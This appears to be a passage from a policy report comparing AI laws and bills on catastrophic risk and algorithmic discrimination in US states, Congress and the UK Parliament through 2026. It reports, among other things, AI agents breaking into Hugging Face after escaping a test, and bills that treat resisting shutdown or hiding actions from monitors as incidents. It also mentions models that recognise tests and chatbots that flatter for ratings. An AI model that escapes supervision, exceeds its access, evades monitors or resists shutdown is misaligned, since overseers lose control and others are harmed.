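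Colorado's law on AI discrimination never took effect. Businesses objected to its scope, its cost and the uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). Legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, LawFuel reports. Musk had cautiously supported a California bill about catastrophes. His support for that bill and xAI's challenge to Colorado's law fit his 2017 view that AI's danger to civilisation is unlike other risks, though xAI also had a commercial reason to object.

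On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

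This is a substantial loss for applicants. Someone who asks for a human review can get an obvious mistake corrected, but cannot tell from one rejection whether a tool favours men. Detecting that requires comparing the tool's results for men and women, which the old duty gave companies a reason to do. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but victims usually have to discover the problem themselves.

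By the end of 2026, Colorado had repealed its original law and was due to start enforcing a weaker one on 1 January 2027. In November, National Law Review advised companies to keep preparing for that date because Congress had become much less likely to override state AI laws.

### California's ban on firing by AI alone

In September 2025, the same month it passed SB 53, California's legislature also passed a use-based bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have barred employers from firing or disciplining workers solely on the basis of an automated system, and required notice when employers used such systems for hiring, promotion and other decisions. The Senate passed it 28 to 9, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, almost the same as the 29 to 8 vote for SB 53.

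Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated the use of AI in employment decisions. He complained that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). A year earlier he had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people use AI. SB 7 did regulate a particular use, and he still found it too broad, so he was more consistent in opposing broad rules than in wanting rules based on use.

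Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, followed it with a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline anyone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, and the employer must tell the worker afterwards. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

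National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". Employers may therefore have as much room to interpret it as they do New York City's hiring law. A reviewer may also simply agree with the software. The duty to consult other evidence reduces that risk only if employers give reviewers enough time to do it.

The final law covers much less than SB 7. It does not apply to hiring, promotion or independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, and workers get no notice before an employer starts using a system. Newsom signed two related bills, one against workplace tools that infer employees' emotions and one requiring employers to disclose when automation causes mass layoffs.

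### The political price of each kind of law

McNerney also wrote SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, which Newsom signed in September 2026. In a statement from his office, McNerney said that powerful AI systems posed "real threats to humanity". SB 813 and his bill on dismissals became law within weeks of each other, so legislators did not have to choose between them.

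Frontier laws and use-based laws have different opponents. A frontier law applies to a handful of companies, and Senator Scott Wiener's office argued that SB 53 largely turned safety commitments those companies had already made into legal duties. A use-based law can affect almost any employer. The coalition against SB 7 included the California Chamber of Commerce, retailers, grocers and local business groups, many of which had no stake in how companies such as OpenAI test their models.

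Frontier laws spread to three states, while Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. This is weak evidence that legislators consider catastrophe more urgent than discrimination, because the frontier laws that passed required less than SB 1047 would have. California legislators gave up SB 1047's duty of care and audits to get SB 53, and protection for job applicants to get SB 947. Colorado legislators gave up the duty to prevent discrimination. In each case, legislators kept duties to disclose information or have a person check a decision, and dropped broader duties to prevent harm.

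## The US Congress: from forums on AI to bills on superintelligence

By December 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier models, but Congress had not. Its members had introduced many bills, including one that would let the government shut models down and another that would ban superintelligence. Ten years earlier, federal officials had considered whether AI might end civilisation and decided that the question should have little effect on policy.

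### The White House report of 2016

The White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a committee of federal officials described the fear that machines might quickly become far more intelligent than people, and that people would then lose control of their future or die out. The committee concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy".

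One reason was that they agreed with private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks was at least decades away. The other was that, for the time being, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on longer-term capabilities. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, called this "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

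The second reason is attractive because people can accept it without estimating the probability of extinction. Better computer security, for example, protects against today's criminals and would also hamper a hostile AI system. But a government that expected to lose control of AI within a few years might want the power to stop a training run, which wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by a program. The two sets of policies are nearly the same only while there is plenty of time, so the second reason depends partly on the first.

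The officials suggested ways to notice if time was running out, such as repeated surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments. Researchers also proposed milestones, but one of them, a robot that could clean a house as well as a person, would have been a poor guide to AI's ability to break into computers.

People who wrote to the White House beforehand disagreed about how to approach the risk. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought officials should avoid alarming language when nobody could quantify the risk. Bostrom's institute at Oxford wanted research on "interruptibility", which means designing AI with no incentive to resist being stopped. Ten years later, interruptibility was the subject of a bill.

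### The Senate's forum on "doomsday scenarios"

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, and three other senators held nine "AI Insight Forums". They devoted the eighth, on 6 December, to "doomsday scenarios". Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside an hour for long-term risks and another for possible solutions.

In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. He added that governments could not reuse the "playbook" of the past fifty years, because general AI would differ from earlier technologies. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) stressed the speed of progress and recalled that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

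Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, returned to the White House's 2016 argument. She told senators that the best way to address AI's theoretical future risks was to address the harm it was already doing to Americans, according to Data & Society (2023). She wanted enforceable rules on transparency, civil rights and data protection, and an option not to use AI. Some of these measures would help with both kinds of risk, since officials can supervise a company more easily if it has to open its records. An option not to use AI would help a job applicant but wouldn't protect anyone from a model that attacks a power grid.

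Andrew Ng complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in Ng (2023), *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He had once compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, made a more detailed sceptical case in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. She compared the fear of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research in case it did.

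The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists could calculate the danger from a well-tested theory and AI forecasters have no such theory. Omaar partly conceded this when she wrote that policymakers could not know which experts were right. She therefore proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to develop tests for human-level AI and plan what to do if somebody built it. The institute would be cheap and useful even to a sceptic, but its tests could miss a system that becomes dangerous at hacking long before it matches people at other tasks.

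Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. The Senate AI Working Group recorded in its 2024 roadmap that more than 150 experts took part in the nine forums. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards, but no law on catastrophic risk followed.

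The House set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members, chaired by the Republican Jay Obernolte and co-chaired by the Democrat Ted Lieu. In their December 2024 report, the members examined AI field by field, including health care, financial services and civil rights, and favoured leaving most oversight to the agencies that already regulate each field. This approach gave existing uses far more weight than the risk of extinction. Less than two years later, Obernolte and Lieu each introduced a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

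### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 members of a House Oversight subcommittee raised both kinds of risk at one roundtable. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive government data to chatbots, AP reported. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to put a real person's likeness into pornographic images. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

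Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. Several members were anxious about Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had recently limited access because of its apparent hacking ability. None of them seems to have treated extinction and existing harms as competing concerns. The roundtable is therefore modest evidence against the fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms, though it is easy to raise both in one meeting.

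On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the breach as exactly the kind of incident that companies should not keep secret. But the breach cannot have inspired either bill, because the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft and a copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public.

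Congress paid far more attention in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned on social media that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him.

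The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Coordination would be relevant to his motives, but would have little bearing on whether he was right. His resignation is some evidence that a person who knew Anthropic's work was sincerely afraid. It adds little to the estimates of the probability of extinction that researchers had already given in surveys, and Bengio had warned senators in person three years earlier. The politics had changed more than the evidence about the risk of extinction, although the Hugging Face attack had made loss of control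 easier to take seriously.

### The bills compared

The main proposals differ in which systems they cover, what harm they are meant to prevent and what the government could do about it.

| Bill | Trigger | Harm or event | Power or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for developers with high revenue and spending | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department could suspend development, release or internal use |
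| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Over $100 million of computing, and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the system | Loss of control; or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Abilities that the bill counts as superintelligence | AI that can dominate people or undermine the government | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |
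| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Computation above a set threshold | Dangers from the most powerful systems | Compulsory government testing before release |
| CLAIM Act and AI Agent Accountability Act | Harm from an AI system or agent | Hacking and, in the CLAIM Act, other conduct that would be unlawful for a person | Victims could sue |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Use of AI agents by an organisation | Agents that escape supervision | Federal security standards |

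### The FRONTIER Act

Sources disagree about when the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, but the congressional record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows 23 July. The confusion probably comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The FRONTIER Act is a shorter bill on part of the same subject.

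Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53. The exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that an earlier chatbot gave the same one.

The bill's highest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

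This is the expected-harm calculation written as legislation. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but a 15 per cent chance raises the expected loss to $300 billion and the model fails. Assessors would need an estimate of the probability of disaster, which none of the companies at the New York City Council hearing was willing to give.

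The definition also sets a minimum number of deaths but no maximum, so extinction counts. If the government values a life at $1 million, even a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $800 billion. Two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because only one of them took extinction seriously. The regulations that the bill calls for might settle this, but regulators would have to decide whether to treat extinction as a serious possibility.

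An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits would protect companies from government misuse of the power, but they suit short emergencies better than a model that remains dangerous for years.

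### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill, co-sponsored by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow a system down, cut off some users or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

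The FRONTIER Act would let the government act on an impending danger, whereas Lieu's bill would let it act only after an incident. Lieu's bill would therefore be useless if the first incident killed everyone. But it counts a system interfering with an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors as an incident, even if no damage results, so the government could respond to early warnings.

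The bill also counts any "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a chatbot that flatters people to get better ratings. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent an absurd shutdown but leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, the incident its supporters cite most. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers companies that offer the technology to others. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of coverage without settling it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test was no longer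 structured once the agents had escaped. That argument wouldn't solve the problem of the unreleased model, but legislators could fix both problems by changing a few words in the bill.

Lieu bases part of his case on an export control directive that the Commerce Department issued on 12 June. It issued the directive because the government thought Anthropic's two most powerful models had inadequate protections against cyberattacks, and both models went offline as a result. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown. The episode supports his case for a better procedure, but it also shows that the government already had some power to act.

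### Bans, tests and lawsuits

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would go much further than either July bill, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until the government set up a new safety agency. In 2017, Musk asked the governors for the same combination of a regulator and a pause.

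How much the ban covers depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. WLRN quotes a summary of the bill that includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance and systems able to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to stop the system. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer might avoid the ban by leaving out one capability.

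Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government to test what AI models can do. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", the two senators wrote in a September letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Government testing would directly address the conflict of interest in companies' own tests, but models that recognise tests would be a problem for government testers too.

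Holding companies liable for harm caused by AI would not require a forecast of the risk. According to National Law Review, Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want liability for hacking by AI agents. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, whatever anyone thinks about the risk of extinction. That incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

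The Stop Rogue AI Act is the closest of these proposals to a use-case assessment. It would direct NIST to help organisations track their AI agents, check who built them and decide which uses to accept. Its sponsors announced it in response to the Hugging Face attack, which shows that one incident can support both methods.

### Federal law and state law

*Pre-emption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his science office to recommend a federal law that would pre-empt conflicting state AI laws (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026). The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

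The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Act targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, so Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's law on dismissals would probably survive.

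This division makes some sense, because a cyberattack can cross state borders in seconds and a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas. An employer's use of hiring software is much easier to examine locally. But the bill would also override state protections before anyone knew whether the federal protections worked, and a president hostile to AI regulation would appoint the officials in charge of those federal protections.

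Lieu accepts pre-emption in principle but rejects a federal law that stops states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. The outline would preserve the Illinois audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, but companies would not get the single national standard in the July bill.

### The case against acting quickly

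Trump dismissed the September warnings within days. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also described AI and data centres as a huge source of economic growth and wrote that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

His question has at least two answers. The executives may expect rules that their companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot, or they may be worried enough to accept the cost. Neither would mean the danger is a hoax. His point about China is stronger, because a pause that binds only American companies could let less careful developers catch up. That counts against the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, but much less against a duty to report incidents, which would slow research very little.

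Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation and should "not smother American innovation". The gap in the Kill Switch Act gives his caution some support, since Congress could easily have passed a bill that did not cover the incident everyone was discussing. But the House then left for a six-week recess without acting, and the delay helps only if someone uses it to improve the bill.

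Trump's opposition was also less complete than his post suggests. The Hindustan Times reported that he had earlier said he favoured kill switches. Cruz, who had questioned Coxon's motives, called the technology "scary stuff" and negotiated with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill on nuclear and biological threats. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks had stalled by 29 September.

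### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress would meet in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the poll does not measure how many voters were thinking about extinction. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills or water, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

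Democrats' majorities are too small for them to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes. Bills with sponsors from both parties therefore have the best chance of passing, which favours the two July bills over the ban on superintelligence.

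Trahan may nevertheless lose her Republican partner, Obernolte, who had not agreed to her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act by 1 December. The rewrite would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. It would address the fastest of Carlsmith's scenarios more directly than the July bill, but without Obernolte's support it would be harder to get past the Senate or the president.

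In November the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members joined. They plan to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when a system malfunctions, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause. A caucus has no formal power to make a company hand over its records, so a committee would have to do that.

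Members could not agree on which committee should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, who had pressed Musk for specifics as governor of Colorado in 2017, wanted a *select committee*, a special panel outside the permanent ones. He complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything", WFTV reported. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint committee of both chambers because AI affects so many fields. Cruz said it made no sense to take the subject away from existing committees, and some incoming House chairs lobbied to protect their own authority.

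The dispute is partly about power, but it also reflects the two ways of judging risk. Permanent committees divide work by subject, such as health, finance or labour. This suits AI used for a known purpose, but a catastrophe would not fall under any single subject. The Kill Switch Act went to the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act went to two other committees. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule one out.

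Some oversight was possible without new laws. Incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House had already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post, still hoped to pass his bill in the *lame-duck session*, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The restrictions most likely to pass in those weeks seemed to be those on exports of AI chips to China, after a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. Any bill that Congress had not passed by 3 January 2027 would lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

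## The UK Parliament: committee reports and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The UK Parliament did most of its work on AI through select committees, which take evidence and make recommendations but cannot pass laws. Four of them weighed AI's danger to humanity against the harm it does in everyday use, and in 2023 and 2024 they gave more attention to the everyday harms. By the end of 2026, one committee wanted a regulator that could halt the training of a dangerous model, and the chair of another had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

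### Twelve challenges

*The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report published in August 2023 by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists twelve challenges for governments, starting with bias and ending with "the Existential challenge". In its brief summary of the last challenge, the committee says that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if this is possible, governments need to protect national security.

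The order is weak evidence of the committee's view, because the committee introduced the list without calling it a ranking. Its warning against seeing AI as "something that creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions" shows its view more clearly. Members preferred to think of AI as a tool that people instruct. This fairly described most chatbots in 2023, but it does not fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which a system can do without being sentient.

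The committee's evidence on bias was more concrete. The Metropolitan Police said it had used live facial recognition six times in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. A scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software, said its accuracy depended on how closely a face had to match a photograph to trigger an alert. With a loose setting, the software showed bias against black people. He believed the police had not been using settings that loose, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch argued that they often had in 2017 and 2018, a dispute that police records could settle.

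The committee wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws. It finished its inquiry in May 2024 and, in the announcement *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, still supported leaving AI to each sector's existing regulators.

### The Lords committee's reasoning

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) compares the two kinds of risk more thoroughly. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and considered the next three years. It complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and asked ministers to concentrate more on AI's benefits and its near-term risks.

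Committee members used a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, to compare very different dangers. A "moderate" risk would kill 41 to 200 people or cost hundreds of millions of pounds. A "catastrophic" one would kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions. The catastrophic threshold is much higher than the one in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The committee dealt with existential risk separately, as a danger beyond the top of the scale.

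Members' main worries for the next three years were cyberattacks, terrorism, images of child sexual abuse and disinformation. They expected AI to make existing crimes cheaper and easier, with at most moderate effects. One witness, who ran a company that fights disinformation, estimated that a Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce similar material for $1,000. Even if the estimate is right, cheaper propaganda does not necessarily persuade more voters.

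Members also discussed bias in recruitment, lending and policing. They cited the Horizon scandal as a warning about trusting technology. In that scandal, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software.

They then considered three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

- **Weapons:** A terrorist group might use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Models could already identify dangerous pathogens and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm, but an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
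- **Cyberattacks:** Future models might move around the internet with little supervision and carry out advanced attacks. Research suggested that no model could do this yet.
- **Infrastructure:** A model built into a power grid or water supply might suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to repair a system whose workings they could not trace.

Witnesses had no good way to measure these dangers. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic but had not agreed on any for an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the Statement on AI Risk, pointed out that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that AI developers could not do this.

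The committee concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but nobody could rule it out. It saw "no cause for panic", but it wanted the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to publish warning signs. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because relying on the voluntary promises of a few firms "would be naïve".

The witnesses disagreed about existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Russell thought such models were only "a piece of the puzzle" because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability a system would seem to need to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to develop that ability.

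The committee judged the chance of an existential catastrophe to be remote but not zero. It was "almost certain" that none would happen within three years and thought it "highly likely" that none would within ten.

The three-year forecast was reasonable given what models could do at the time, but the ten-year forecast is harder to defend. Members had just described the lack of warning signs for a catastrophe as an "intelligence blind spot", yet they were confident about a less well-understood danger over a much longer period. They also overstated their findings in the summary, calling concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" when their evidence showed only that the chance was small and that experts disagreed about the timing. As the expected-harm calculation shows, even a small chance of killing everyone can justify a lot of concern.

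### Seven paragraphs out of 259

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger's objection that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk, which he took as a sign that the committee did not take the danger very seriously. The committee had also written that it hoped concerns about existential risk would decline, and he was "not happy to rely on hope". He told the House that Geoffrey Hinton had replied "It's a good time to be 76" when Strasburger asked him for good news about AI.

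Counting paragraphs is a crude test. The seven paragraphs are less than 3 per cent of the report's 259, but much of the report is about copyright, competition and computing power, and another 13 paragraphs cover catastrophic risk. Strasburger also mentioned the committee's three-year forecast but not its ten-year one, which made its members sound more short-sighted than they were.

Strasburger's better argument was that humanity gets no second chance after an existential catastrophe. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared precautions against such disasters to fire insurance. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, because they could not afford the loss. But Strasburger did not say which precautions the government should pay for, or how much it should be willing to spend.

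Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, thought the greatest danger was that the UK would miss AI's opportunities. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed with its members that a catastrophe was not imminent. He still thought the risk needed "a regulatory response".

Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied for the government that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He quoted both Hinton's warnings and the view of Meta's Yann LeCun that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". He promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. Existing regulators would continue to deal with particular uses. But when asked about compulsory safety tests, he defended the voluntary system.

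Labour had promised binding rules for those companies in its 2024 election manifesto. The new government was expected to announce a bill that July but removed it from the King's Speech at the last minute, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. A Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that ministers had still not introduced a bill.

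### How the Lords' judgement has held up

The three years covered by the committee's forecast end in February 2027. By December 2026 no AI disaster was known to have killed 1,000 people in the UK, so the forecast will probably be right. But this would not settle the committee's disagreement with Strasburger, who also thought the probability was small.

The reasons behind the forecast have held up less well. The Hugging Face attack, less than two and a half years after the report came out, resembled what the committee had described as a future danger. The agents also showed some progress towards the long-term planning that Russell had said was missing, which weakens the case for confidence about the next ten years.

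The committee's advice about catastrophic risk looks much better. Agreed indicators might have helped OpenAI's staff to act on the warning signs they saw before the attack. Strasburger was right that the committee was too relaxed about loss of control, but its proposals for warning signs and compulsory tests would have done more to reduce that danger than anything he suggested in the debate.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

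Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He did so under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Such bills rarely pass unless the government supports them.

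Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement in 2027, when the UK would hold the G20 presidency. The letter shows that the idea has support across parties, but not that it could win a vote, because the signatories make up roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses.

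The government said the bill was not the right approach, though in the same month Louise Haigh, in effect the deputy prime minister, warned that AI without proper guardrails posed "huge risks to our national security and society", according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, wanted people to be neither complacent nor "hyperbolic", and to have confidence in the UK's existing safeguards.

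A good argument for the government's refusal is that American and Chinese companies lead AI development, so a British ban would not reach most of the research and might drive the rest abroad. The signatories had partly answered this by also asking for an international agreement. A ban at home might make British negotiators more credible, since they would be asking other countries to accept a rule the UK already followed, but it would achieve little if those countries refused. As with the US bill to ban superintelligence, the ban's effect would also depend heavily on how the law defined the word.

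### One legislator with both concerns

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. He took over while it was investigating AI. The committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) includes the transcript of a hearing on 4 February, which lists Lord Alton of Liverpool as chair and Sobel as an ordinary member. Sobel was chair by September, when the committee announced its findings in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

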